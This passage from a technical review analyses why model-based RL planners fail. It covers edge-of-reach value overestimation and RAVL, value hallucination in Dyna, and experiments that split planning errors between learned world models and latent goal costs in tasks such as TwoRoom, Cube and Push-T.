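Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the value function. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of numbered squares, at most one square per step. The recordings cover squares 1 to 3, and every imagined rollout starts on one of these squares and lasts two steps. The robot can reach square 4 on the first step but square 5 only on the second, when the rollout ends, so it never takes an action from square 5.

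Square 5 is an *edge-of-reach* state, meaning that some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. A Bellman update for square 4 uses the value of square 5, but no update corrects the value of square 5. If the untrained network outputs 50 for square 5, when the true value is 0, the value of square 4 becomes 45 and that of square 3 becomes 40.5, with a discount factor of 0.9. The policy learns to walk to square 5 and ignores rewards elsewhere.

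The world model is correct in this example, since stepping forward from square 4 does lead to square 5. In ordinary training with full-length attempts, the robot would also act from square 5 and find that it is worthless. In a large state space, training steers the policy toward states whose untrained values are too high. Because one network estimates all the values, raising the estimate for square 4 may also raise the estimate for square 5, and both can keep climbing.

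An uncertainty penalty can hide this problem by accident. Squares 4 and 5 lie outside the recordings, so a learned model is likely to be uncertain there, and the penalty reduces the reward for going there. When the dynamics are perfect, the penalty disappears and nothing discourages the policy from going to square 5.

To test the explanation, Sims and colleagues built a simple environment in which an agent moves around a plane by adding each action to its position. Rollouts started inside a central square and lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. Training used the true dynamics throughout. The policy improved at first, then began to move toward states from which it had never acted. Eventually it headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward, while the value estimates grew without limit.

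They then repeated the training but supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states. These made up only 0.4% of the states in training, yet the correction restored success. This is strong evidence for the hypothesis in this environment, because the test changed only the values thought to cause the failure. The correction is not a practical remedy, since it requires knowing the correct values.

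The benchmark results support the same conclusion. With learned dynamics and no penalty, value estimates rose above 10 billion. At a discount factor of 0.99, estimates that large would be correct only if rewards were about 100 million per step. The table compares average rewards in the imagined rollouts with those under the true dynamics.

| Robot and recordings | Reward per step in the model | True reward per step |
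|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

If the policy had been finding model errors that produced huge imagined rewards, those rewards would have appeared in the middle column. The comparison rules out such errors as the source of the enormous values, though smaller model errors could still have affected the policy.

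The remedy, RAVL, uses an ensemble of value functions, usually ten. Each Bellman update uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. The estimates tend to be similar for states where training has corrected them and to differ for edge-of-reach states. If the estimates for square 5 range from −20 to 50, the update uses −20, so the robot has no reason to go there. In the simple environment, the estimates varied much more at edge-of-reach states, and RAVL performed almost as well as the version with corrected values.

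RAVL worked with both kinds of dynamics on the benchmark, as the earlier table shows. The comparison slightly favours RAVL, because the researchers retuned one of its settings for the true dynamics, while the penalty methods had no equivalent setting left to tune. That advantage is unlikely to explain the gap between 101.2 and 7.2.

### When a remedy suppresses the wrong fault

Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier methods had mainly been addressing the edge-of-reach problem without anyone realising it. They also compared MOPO's penalty with the spread of RAVL's value estimates and found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three sets of recordings. These correlations are moderate at best, so the penalty is only a rough indicator of where the values are unreliable. The experiments with perfect dynamics are much stronger evidence for the conclusion than these correlations are.

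An improvement after adding a penalty therefore can't show that a planner had been exploiting its world model. The penalty might have hidden a goal error instead. Suppose a reward model scores a pose too highly because a claw blocks the camera's view of the ball, and no recording shows that pose. A penalty for unfamiliar states would discourage the pose too. The engineer might then think the penalty had fixed the dynamics, but the fault could return once better data made the world model confident about the pose.

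Researchers still use both forms of pessimism. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a MOPO-style penalty to train policies for real robots and describes it as a way to avoid overfitting to model errors. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts that leave the region where the model is considered reliable, and gives the end state a reward of zero from then on. That rule could suppress both faults at once, because it replaces an unreliable prediction and substitutes a fixed value for an untrained one.

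World-model errors may still do harm, despite the perfect-dynamics result. Sims and colleagues note that the edge-of-reach problem dominates on these benchmarks because the learned models are already very accurate over short rollouts. They expect other tasks to have both problems and say that RAVL can be combined with an uncertainty penalty. In their tests on a benchmark that uses camera images, RAVL worked better with the penalty than without it.

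Four years earlier, in *Hallucinating Value*, Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) had described a related problem that does begin with an error in the world model. They studied Dyna, an older design in which an agent updates its value function with both real and imagined transitions. Edge-of-reach states can be real, but an imperfect model sometimes predicts a state that can't exist, such as a cube halfway inside the table. The agent never visits that impossible state, so experience never corrects its value. If the value happens to be high, updates that use it make the actions leading there look good.

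*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee et al., 2024) avoids the problem by running the model backwards. The method starts from a state the agent has visited and predicts which earlier states and actions could have led to it. It then updates the value of the earliest imagined state, using the predicted rewards along the way and the value of the real state at the end. The model may still invent an impossible earlier state, but the update changes only that state's value and doesn't use it to update the value of a real state.

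Aminmansour and colleagues compared this method with three other versions of Dyna in an environment designed to produce the problem. Only their method avoided failure when the model was imperfect, and they saw the same pattern in three classic test environments. The backward method succeeded without making the world model accurate. A perfect forward model would also have prevented the failure, because it would never have predicted an impossible state. When a failure requires both a wrong prediction and an untrained value, fixing either one can prevent it, so a successful fix doesn't show that the other part was sound.

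## Replaying a plan in the real environment

An engineer can find the fault more directly by testing a particular plan. The engineer records the outcome the world model predicted for the plan, carries out the plan without replanning, and scores the real outcome with the same learned goal. If the real outcome scores much lower than the predicted one, the prediction was wrong in a way that affected the planner. If the score stays high even though the real outcome is bad, the learned goal is wrong.

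### Splitting the error of one plan

The total error in a plan's score is, as before, the sum of a world-model part and a goal part. To derive this, write ŝ for the imagined outcome and s for the real one, Ĝ for the learned goal and G for the intended goal. The total error is Ĝ(ŝ) − G(s), and subtracting Ĝ(s) and adding it back gives

Ĝ(ŝ) − G(s) = [Ĝ(ŝ) − Ĝ(s)] + [Ĝ(s) − G(s)].

The first bracket is the world-model part and the second is the goal part. The identity is exact, however large the errors are.

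Suppose a plan for moving the cube has these scores:

| | Imagined outcome | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Learned goal | 10 | 4 |
| Intended goal | 5 | 3 |

The total error is 10 − 3 = 7. The learned score falls from 10 to 4 when the real outcome replaces the imagined one, so the world-model part is 6. The learned goal gives the real outcome a score of 4, but its true score is 3, so the goal part is 1.

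The engineer could also switch to the intended goal first and to the real outcome second:

Ĝ(ŝ) − G(s) = [Ĝ(ŝ) − G(ŝ)] + [G(ŝ) − G(s)].

Now the goal part is 10 − 5 = 5 and the world-model part is 5 − 3 = 2. Both calculations are correct, but the world-model part is larger in the first and the goal part is larger in the second.

They differ because the learned goal scores the imagined outcome 5 points too high and the real one only 1 point too high. Perhaps the world model wrongly predicts that the gripper will hide the gap between cube and square, and the reward model counts a hidden gap as a success. Correcting the world model would remove the scene that the reward model scores wrongly, while correcting the reward model would give that scene a much lower score. Either correction removes the same 4 points, so those points come from the two errors combined. The order makes no difference when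 the learned goal is wrong by the same amount on both outcomes.

A goal error and a world-model error can also cancel. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) compares the rewards along an imagined rollout with those at the same steps of the real one, and points out that they can match even when the imagined states are wrong. Suppose an imagined outcome deserves a reward of 5, the real one deserves 3, and the learned goal gives both 3. The first order gives 0 for both parts of the error, while the second gives −2 for the goal part and 2 for the world-model part.

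The first order is usually more practical because it applies the intended goal only to real outcomes. The second requires someone to judge an imagined outcome, which may exist only as a latent. Theoretical work often uses the first order too. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates the reward model's own error from the error caused by applying it to imagined states.

In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on the gap in return that, like the simulation lemma, has one term for each learned part. The world-model term is multiplied by a measure of how sharply the reward can change between neighbouring states, so the same prediction error can lead to a larger gap under one goal than under another. The limit held in all 525 of their tests, but the median gap was about 1/65 of the limit, so calculating the limit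 can't replace measuring the gap for a particular plan.

### Three replayed failures

Splitting one plan's error into its sources doesn't show that the planner chose badly, because an error that affects every plan equally doesn't change their ranking. To check the choice, the engineer also has to replay at least one plan that the planner rejected.

In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the lost return into the loss that the planner would suffer even with a perfect model and the further effect of the learned model. They prove that observing the system's ordinary operation isn't enough to determine this division, because it depends on actions that the system never takes. In their example, any method that only observes can be wrong, on average, by at least half of the total loss, however many episodes it sees. Trying the missing actions can reveal the division. Their learned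 model includes both the dynamics and the reward, so the division doesn't separate errors in one from errors in the other.

In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) replayed rejected plans from failed episodes of a cube-moving task. The planner, CEM, used LeWorldModel, the world model in which Sommer and Schilling found false grasps. Its learned goal was to minimize the squared latent distance to a goal image. The researchers restored the simulator to the moment of the decision and carried out another plan that CEM had considered in the same search.

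In one failure, the original plan left the cube 10.00 cm from its goal, while the alternative brought it to within 1.49 cm and succeeded. When the researchers encoded the two real outcomes, the goal measure gave 207.37 for the failure and 345.24 for the success. Lower values are better, so a planner using this measure would have chosen the failed plan over the alternative even with perfect predictions. This is a goal error, but the identity can't be used to calculate its size because centimetres and latent distances have no common scale. Zeng and colleagues don't report the predicted values for this case, so the world model may have been wrong as well.

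In another failure, the costs of the encoded real outcomes ranked the plans correctly, at 227.16 for the failed plan and 81.32 for a successful alternative. The predicted costs, 2.87 and 55.00, reversed that ranking. The world model underestimated the failed plan's cost by 224 and the alternative's by only 26. The difference between these errors, 198, exceeded the alternative's real advantage of 146.

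The third failure occurred after the appearance of the images changed, although the robot, the cube and the goal were in the same positions as before. The planner succeeded when the researchers restored the original appearance for the first planning decision only. The encoder supplies latents to both the world model and the goal measure, so we can't use this result to attribute the failure to either one.

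Zeng and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and say that the replays don't isolate a single cause inside the network. CEM also averages its best candidates to choose the action, so ranking the alternative first might not have changed what the robot did.

### Replaying whole sets of candidates

With only two plans, a useless goal measure has an even chance of ordering them correctly. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 candidate plans from each of 64 starting states per task. They ranked the plans by predicted cost and by the cost of the encoded real outcome, then compared both rankings with the physical distance from the goal. The table gives the rank correlations for LeWorldModel.

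| Task | Using predicted outcomes | Using real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher (a jointed arm) | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block) | 0.193 | 0.631 |

On Reacher, the goal measure ranked real outcomes almost perfectly, so nearly all the ranking errors came from prediction. On Push-T, replacing predicted outcomes with real ones improved the ranking a lot, but substantial errors remained. On a cube task, both correlations were close to zero, as they were for four other types of world model. The correctly ranked pair in PhyLatent is therefore weak evidence that the goal measure was sound.

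Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, asked how good the top-scoring candidate was. For each of 144 episodes per task, they carried out the 64 candidates from the last round of a small CEM search. Their measure, normalised regret, is 0 if the score always picks the best candidate and 1 if it does no better than a random pick. These are the results for JEPA-WM, one of two published world models they tested:

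| Task | Using predicted outcomes | Using real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze (moving a ball through a maze) | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reaching past a wall with a robot arm | 0.94 | 0.83 |

In Zhang and Li's tests, the world model was the main problem on PointMaze, but on Push-T perfect prediction would barely have improved the choice of plan. Min and colleagues' result on Push-T looks different, but the two studies used different models and candidates. Min and colleagues also measured the ranking of the whole set, while Zhang and Li measured only the top pick. A goal measure can separate good plans from terrible ones and still fail to rank the good ones correctly. A replay's result therefore applies to the candidates tested and may not apply to the task in general.

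Carrying out every candidate also shows whether the search found a successful plan. On PointMaze, 90.3% of the final sets contained one, but the top-scoring plan succeeded in only 56.2% of episodes. On Push-T, 26.4% of the sets contained one, so most of the failures on that task would have remained even if the planner had always chosen the best candidate.

Min and colleagues found, as Lutter and colleagues had, that the size of the prediction error was a poor guide to its effect on planning. They divided the error into a shift common to all candidate plans from the same starting state and an error in the differences between candidates. In a second test, with 256 new starting states per task, the common shift was the larger error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking and the selected plans more than correcting only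 the shift did, even though it left more prediction error.

### Comparing scores directly with the simulator

Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, tested the planner's score as a whole. In their simulated tasks, a small disc has to reach a coloured zone or push small objects into one. For each of 30 scenes, they drew 64 action sequences from the first round of CEM, recorded the planner's cost for each, and ran them all in the simulator. They then compared the ranking by planner's cost with the ranking by actual outcome.

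On the easiest task, where the disc only has to reach the zone, the ordinary LeWorldModel had a rank correlation of −0.02. A version also trained to infer the action from two successive latents reached 0.84, with a clear positive correlation in all 30 scenes. The test alone can't show which part of the model caused the error, because it never scores the encoded real outcome. Other measurements suggested that the encoder was at fault. When a separate network tried to locate the disc from the ordinary model's latents, it was off by 163 pixels on average, about as bad as always guessing the mean position.

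On a harder task, the improved model's correlation was only 0.12. The sampled actions typically moved the object by less than 3 pixels, so their outcomes barely differed. A low correlation can therefore occur because all the sampled plans have similarly little effect. One partly repaired model ranked sequences slightly better than the full version (0.88 against 0.84), but its planning success rate was 7.8 percentage points lower.

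*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) computes cost with a known formula from the positions of the block and the pusher in a version of Push-T. The model predicts those positions, so the same formula can score both imagined and real outcomes. The goal error is zero by design, and any gap between predicted and real cost is a world-model error.

Pandya used the simulator to score the same 256 plans exactly from each of 1,911 states, and compared models trained only on demonstrations with models also trained on the results of altered actions. The extra data raised the average rank correlation from 0.49 to 0.80. It also reduced the selection regret (the real cost of the chosen plan minus that of the best available plan) from 7.56 to 2.77, measured roughly in pixels.

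Even the better models overestimated progress during control. They predicted that their chosen plans would make 10.9 pixels of progress, but the plans made only 1.2. When the simulator scored the candidate plans instead, with the same learned policy proposing them, the block covered 12.2 percentage points more of the target. This is evidence that inaccurate scores were harming control. The lower regret is harder to interpret, because the cost also rewards moving the pusher closer to the block. In one of Pandya's examples, the plan with the lower real cost didn't move the block.

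### What a replay needs

To compare several plans fairly, an engineer has to start each one from exactly the same state, which can be difficult even in a simulator. You et al. found that setting the positions in Push-T doesn't restore the physics software's internal state, so they restarted the episode and repeated every earlier action before testing each candidate plan. Pandya says that branching from arbitrary states is not a way to collect data on real hardware. Someone can put a real cube back by hand, but small differences in its position may change whether a grasp holds. If the environment is random, a single replay may be lucky or unlucky, so the engineer needs to average the results of many.

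Measuring the goal part also requires the true score of the real outcome. In all the replays above, that score came from the simulator's record of positions. With a reward model trained on human judgements, people would have to judge the outcomes again, and they could make the same mistake as the reward model if a claw blocks the camera's view.

Without a true score, the engineer can measure only the world-model part. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison using each model's own encoder, and notes that it tests the consistency of rollouts, while success at the physical task needs a separate test. A small world-model part can be a bad sign. When Min and colleagues trained LeWorldModel without the component that keeps latents spread out, the latents collapsed together. Prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but planning success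 fell on every task because the goal measure no longer distinguished between outcomes.

The larger studies don't rely on a handful of chosen cases, but they cover only a few simulated tasks, and Zhang and Li tested only the first decision of each episode. A replay also follows one plan to the end, without replanning to correct errors. With the small search on PointMaze, JEPA-WM succeeded in 61.8% of episodes when it followed a single plan and in 89.6% when it replanned. Many errors that a replay exposes would therefore never cause a failure in normal use.

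## Replacing the goal and the dynamics in turn

A replay tests one plan or one set of plans. To measure how much each part contributes to failures across a whole task, researchers can replace that part, let the planner attempt the task again and count the successes. An *oracle swap* replaces one learned part with the true one and changes nothing else. However, the result of swapping only the dynamics may depend on the learned goal that scores the predictions. A four-cell experiment avoids this problem by testing both the learned and the true dynamics with both the original goal measure and a better one.

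### Planners that aim for a picture

Most of the experiments below use planners that receive a goal image and look for the plan with the lowest

cost = ‖ẑ − z‖²,

which is the squared straight-line distance between the predicted final latent ẑ and the goal image's latent z. If latents had only two numbers, a prediction of (1, 2) and a goal of (4, 6) would give a cost of 3² + 4² = 25.

This kind of planner suits a four-cell experiment because the cost is a separate formula, which researchers can change without retraining the encoder or the world model. They can also replace the world model with the true dynamics by running each candidate plan in a copy of the simulator and encoding the final image. All four cells use the same encoder, so the experiment can't isolate the encoder's faults.

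You et al. ran the experiment with LeWorldModel, whose latents have 192 dimensions. Their CEM planner runs for 30 rounds, comparing 300 plans of 25 actions in each, then carries out the whole resulting plan before planning again. They took each start and goal from the same recorded episode, so every goal was reachable. The *offset* is the number of recorded steps between the two, and the planner has twice that many steps to reach the goal.

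### Why straight-line distance misleads

In TwoRoom, the task with the dot and the doorway, this cost ranks positions correctly only near the goal. The planner reached 91% of goals at an offset of 25 but only 27% at an offset of 75. In three failed episodes that You and colleagues mapped, the dot got stuck at points where the cost was among the lowest 30% on the map, although the shortest route to the goal was still 83 to 109 pixels long.

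The latents still contained the dot's position. Methods that drew a two-dimensional map using only each latent's nearest neighbours recovered the layout of the two rooms. Distances on these maps had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 with real distances. Methods that used straight-line distances between all the latents folded the layout onto itself, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.32.

You and colleagues therefore suggest that the latents lie near a curved surface, rather like a floor plan that someone has rolled up. Two points on neighbouring layers of the roll are close together through the air but far apart along the paper. Their replacement cost estimates the distance along the paper:

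1. Encode 5,000 training images. Link two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and give the link a length equal to the straight-line distance between their latents.
2. Compute the shortest route through the links between every pair of images. This happens once, before any planning.
3. During planning, connect the predicted latent and the goal latent to their four nearest images each. The cost is the length of the shortest route between the two. If they are already close neighbours, use the straight-line distance.

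For example, suppose a predicted latent is 2 units from a stored image, the goal is 3 units from another, and the links between those images add up to 40. The route from prediction to goal is then 45 units long, even if the straight-line distance is only 12.

With the learned dynamics unchanged, this graph cost raised the success rate at the longest offsets from 27% to 95% on TwoRoom, from 81% to 100% on Reacher, from 35% to 51% on Cube and from 13% to 28% on Push-T. Each figure covers 300 start-goal pairs, with three planner runs per pair.

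The improvement might instead have come from keeping the planner away from unreliable predictions, as the penalties in MOPO do, because a predicted latent far from every stored image gets a high graph cost. To test this, You and colleagues kept the connections to stored images but replaced the routes between images with straight lines. On TwoRoom at an offset of 75, this version reached 41% of goals, compared with 95% for the full graph cost. On Cube, it did no better than the original cost. Most of the gain must therefore come from the routes.

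### The four cells

The table gives the success rate, in percent, for each of the four combinations. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much the gain from making both changes exceeds the sum of the gains from making each change alone.

| Task and offset | Old cost, learned dynamics | Old cost, true dynamics | Graph cost, learned dynamics | Graph cost, true dynamics | Excess joint gain |
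|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 | 92 | 84 | 100 | 100 | 8 |
| TwoRoom, 50 | 65 | 58 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| TwoRoom, 75 | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 | 11 |
| Cube, 25 | 44 | 56 | 59 | 76 | 5 |
| Cube, 50 | 44 | 52 | 53 | 71 | 10 |
| Cube, 100 | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 | 17 |
| Push-T, 25 | 90 | 94 | 88 | 95 | 3 |
| Push-T, 50 | 43 | 58 | 61 | 84 | 8 |
| Push-T, 100 | 14 | 13 | 28 | 36 | 9 |

On Cube at an offset of 100, the original planner reached 31% of goals. True dynamics alone raised this to 38%, a gain of 7 points, and the graph cost alone raised it to 50%, a gain of 19. Both changes together raised it to 74%, which is more than the 57% expected if the gains added or the 61% expected if the proportional improvements multiplied.

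How much the world model's errors hurt the planner on this task therefore depends on the cost function. Using the true dynamics added 7 points with the old cost function and 24 with the graph cost. An engineer who tried only the old one could have concluded that the world model hardly mattered. The gains probably differ because a correct prediction helps only if the cost function ranks it correctly. The same dependence made the split of a single plan's error between the dynamics and the cost function change with the order in which they were replaced.

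The estimate that at least 17 of the 100 Cube goals needed both changes relies on the oversimplified assumption that neither change ever turned a success into a failure. The graph cost sometimes does worse than the old cost. In the larger test with learned dynamics, it did better on 96 of 300 Cube pairs at this offset and worse on 26.

The four-cell results are also less precise than those of the larger test. Running every candidate in the simulator is slow, so You et al. used only 100 pairs and a single run of the planner. The 95% interval for the 24-point gain is 15 to 33 points, and they give no interval for the excess of 17. The excess is positive in all nine rows, though, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

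With both changes, the planner still missed 26% of Cube goals. The true dynamics are exact, so these failures must come from the encoder, the search or the graph cost, which is better than the old cost but not exact. You et al. suspect that the problem arises at the moment of contact. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube can't lift it, but it may look almost the same as one holding the cube, so the two states may have similar latents.

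More search did little to improve results with the old cost. Sampling four times as many candidates added at most 3.2 points at the longest offset of each task. The planner may still have sampled in the wrong places, which is how Gao and colleagues explain failures on TwoRoom and Cube. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also found that changing the planner, with the same cost and budget, avoided many failures of similar models.

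### The same fault in other models

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studied a separate reproduction of LeWorldModel that reached 94% of goals on TwoRoom at an offset of 25 and 26% at an offset of 100. Singh first checked the dynamics by running the world model on recorded actions. After 75 steps, its error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved. The planner looked 25 steps ahead, so a breakdown in long predictions couldn't easily explain the missed goals.

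The cost function was a more likely cause of the failures. The average latent distance was 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart and 20.7 for positions 100 to 120 units apart, but it fell to 19.9 for positions more than 150 units apart. A plan that moves the dot away from a distant goal can therefore lower the cost. In 26 of the 37 failures at the longer offset, the dot finished farther from the goal than it started.

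Singh then tried two other cost functions without retraining the encoder or the world model. The first uses a linear formula to read the dot's position from each latent and measures the distance between the two positions. The second is a small network trained to predict the number of steps between two frames of a recorded episode. The table shows success at an offset of 100 for both Singh's reproduction and the originally released LeWorldModel weights.

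| Cost | Singh's reproduction | Original authors' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26% | 14% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Predicted number of steps | 98% | 34% |

In the reproduction, changing only the cost raised success from 26% to 98%. The step-predicting network's cost correlated less closely with spatial distance than the distance between decoded positions did (0.82 against 0.99), but it led to better plans. For positions equally far apart in space, the network's cost was 24% higher when they were on opposite sides of the wall, whereas the distance between decoded positions doesn't reflect the wall.

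These results come from one simple environment, with one training run for each set of weights and 50 episodes for each figure. Singh also kept the learned dynamics throughout, so the experiment covers only two of the four cells. On the reproduced weights, the repaired planner succeeded 98% of the time, so the world model's errors can account for very few failures there. On the original weights, the planner failed to reach 30% of goals even with the best cost function, and the experiment doesn't show why.

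Singh also compared four sets of weights and found that the planner reached more distant goals when latent distance followed real distance more closely. The training methods differed in several ways, so this is only a correlation. The paper's figures don't quite support its further claim that success rose as prediction accuracy fell. The original authors' weights had both a larger one-step error (0.410 against 0.116) and a lower success rate than the reproduction.

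A November 2026 paper, *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, found the same kind of fault with general-purpose image encoders that weren't trained on the task. The tests applied the cost to pictures of real positions, so the world model couldn't have caused any misordering. They included 16 new combinations of layout and goal in DotWall, another two-room task. For pairs of positions in the room opposite the goal, the original cost identified the one with the shorter route 48.5% of the time, which is about chance.

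They then trained a small network to adjust the latents before the cost compares them. It learned from the order of pictures in successful attempts, on the assumption that later pictures are usually closer to the goal. The encoder, world model and planner settings stayed the same. Success rose from 54% to 98% in DotWall and from 82% to 96% in a U-shaped maze, with 50 cases in each.

Most of the improvement in DotWall came from goals in the other room, where successes rose from 6 to 24 out of 25. The planner also solved every case it had solved before. On the new layouts, the adjusted cost correctly ordered 77.1% of the pairs across the wall, so the network hadn't just memorised one doorway. However, both environments are two-dimensional navigation tasks, where a wall makes straight-line distance especially misleading.

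### When true dynamics make the planner worse

In TwoRoom, replacing the learned model with the true dynamics lowered the planner's success rate under the old cost by 5 to 8 points at every offset. You and colleagues examined the failures at an offset of 25. With the true dynamics, the planner missed 16 goals, 11 of which it had reached with the learned model. In all 11 cases, the dot stopped beside the doorway, between 32 and 68 pixels from the goal.

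From each stopping place, the cost rises along the straight line towards the goal and drops below its starting value only very near the goal. A planner with exact predictions therefore scores a small advance as worse than staying put. You and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have done better because its prediction errors underestimated the cost of some plans that advanced towards the goal, which would have helped the dot leave places where it would otherwise have stayed stuck.

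Judging by the figures, true dynamics also reached three goals that the learned model had missed. A split as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so this offset alone is weak evidence that true dynamics lower success. However, they also lowered success at the other two offsets. In a separate experiment by Gao and colleagues with the same kind of cost, true dynamics lowered success from 87.7% to 85.5% over 600 TwoRoom episodes, but raised it from 66.2% to 76.8% on Cube.

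With the graph cost, using the true dynamics no longer hurt performance. At an offset of 75, it raised the success rate from 94% to 100%, fixing six cases in which the dot had become stuck against the wall beside the doorway. The world model's errors therefore caused all the failures that remained once the cost was improved, but replacing only the dynamics would have suggested that the model was harmless or even useful.

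Ngo and colleagues predicted this pattern, arguing that better predictions could make a planner with a biased reward model perform worse. Measurements in TwoRoom show the pattern, although the effect is small and the error is in a distance between latents rather than a reward model.

### Costs that work only on real outcomes

A cost can also rank real outcomes well but fail on predicted ones, as Min and colleagues found on Reacher. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The cost ranked a randomly chosen success ahead of a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time on real outcomes but only 54% of the time on predicted ones, where guessing would give 50%.

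The search made this worse by choosing plans that the model overrated. CEM's plan with the lowest predicted cost failed on 68 of 112 tasks. In all 68, the real outcome had a higher cost than the predicted outcome, typically 2.3 times as high. An engineer who checked the cost function only on real images would have found little wrong with it.

This problem may explain why Singh's step-predicting network did much worse on the original authors' weights. The network was trained on pairs of real frames, but during planning it has to compare an imagined latent with a real goal. On the reproduction, its average error was 3% larger for imagined latents than for real ones. On the original authors' weights, where the world model was less accurate, its average error was 74% larger, with 18.0 steps for imagined latents and 10.4 for real ones.

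Singh trained a second version on both real and imagined latents, which reduced the difference to 11%. The 34% success rate in the table is for this version, so the mismatch that Singh measured can't be the whole explanation. Another part may be that the imagined latents in training came from recorded actions, while CEM searches for unusual actions that score well. Lutter and colleagues' ball passed through the cup only on action sequences of that kind. The linear formula for position worked better, perhaps because a simple formula's errors grow more gradually on unfamiliar latents.

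### Fitting a reward to a faulty model

The true reward function may not be the best one for planning with imagined states. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* shows this with a version of Shooter, the game with a spaceship and three targets, in which the bullseyes stay still. A hit produces an explosion whose shape shows whether the shot was worth 10 or 20 points.

The world model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous picture. The patch is too small to include the bullet below the target, so the model draws a garbled explosion that never occurs in the game. A reward function written from the rules matches exact shapes, so it gives the garbled explosion no points. The planner then predicts no reward for hitting a target, even though the reward function is correct for every picture the real game can produce.

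The game's rules don't define a reward for a garbled explosion, because the game never shows one. For planning, that reward should be 20 if the same actions would have hit a bullseye in the real game. Talvitie therefore runs the same actions in the model and in the game, and trains the reward model to predict the real reward from the imagined picture.

With this training, the planner did about as well as one with a perfect world model, although the explosions were still garbled. The planner failed with the "perfect" reward function and did poorly with a reward model trained only on real pictures.

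Talvitie also proves a bound that explains why this can work. Let s be the real state after t steps and z the imagined state after the same actions. The average error in predicted value is at most

Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · E|R(s, a) − R̂(z, a)|,

where R is the true reward, R̂ is the learned reward, and E is an average over the rollouts. There is no separate term for wrong states. If the imagined pictures are wrong but produce the right rewards, the bound is zero. The proof requires an environment without randomness and rollouts whose actions don't depend on the state.

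This complicates the four-cell experiment. An engineer who replaced the fitted reward with the true one, but kept the faulty model, would see the planner fail and might wrongly blame the true reward. Replacing only the model could also cause a failure, because this training doesn't guarantee that the fitted reward is right for accurate pictures. Either swap alone could therefore make the planner worse, even though replacing both parts would make it better.

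### Wrong aims and poor measures of progress

Arguably, none of the image-goal planners had the wrong goal. The image shows what people wanted, and the cost is zero when the latent matches it. The fault is in how the cost compares plans that fall short. A reward model has a more serious fault if it gives its highest score to a claw blocking the camera's view of a ball, because nobody wanted that outcome.

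The objection is largely right about what these experiments measured. When a rollout ends before the goal, the cost acts as a value function, estimating the work that remains. That depends on where the walls are, and therefore on the dynamics. Singh's network learned about the wall from the number of steps between recorded frames, so replacing the old cost with it also gave the planner new information about the environment. The "goal" side of a four-cell experiment can therefore include some knowledge of the dynamics.

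*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) shows how much a poor measure of progress can hurt planning even when neither the dynamics nor the measure is learned. On 16 Metaworld tasks, the planner used the real simulator to predict five steps ahead and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from their targets. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away but only 41% when it was 20 steps away, almost the same as the 40% it achieved with a learned model.

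True distance is a poor guide here because an arm may first have to increase it by moving its gripper around an object to grasp it. If the rollout ends during that detour, a plan that starts the grasp scores worse than one that does nothing useful. Closer targets help. Alrasheed and colleagues raised the learned planner's success on distant goals from 30% to 76% by giving it intermediate targets from an expert's demonstration.

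This suggests a way to test whether a learned goal measures progress poorly or has the wrong aim. The planner is given the true dynamics, a horizon long enough to reach the intended outcome, and a set of candidates that includes a plan that reaches it. If the learned goal only measures progress poorly, that plan should now score best. If the reward model scores the deceptive claw pose higher than the intended outcome, the planner will still choose the deceptive pose whenever a candidate reaches it.

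Lengthening the horizon alone isn't enough for CEM to reach every goal. At an offset of 25 in TwoRoom, the recorded actions would have taken the dot to the goal within a single rollout, at a cost of about zero. With exact predictions and the old cost, CEM still missed 16 of 100 goals. The old cost would have ranked a successful plan first, but it steered the search away from such plans before CEM sampled one.

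The four-cell design also works for wrong goals. An engineer could pair both the learned and the true dynamics with each of two scoring methods, a reward model and a trusted score, then count how often the robot actually grasps the ball. The trusted score would be much harder to obtain, though, because the planner in You et al. scores 9,000 candidates each time it plans, far too many for people to judge by hand. In a simulator, a program could check whether the claw touches the ball, but many intended goals have no such test.

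The effects may not be the same size with a reward model either. All nine settings in You and colleagues' paper use a goal image, and the dots that failed in TwoRoom mostly got stuck. If a reward model scores the deceptive pose above the correct one, the planner might lose much more than 5 to 8 points under true dynamics.

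## Varying the search and injecting errors of known size

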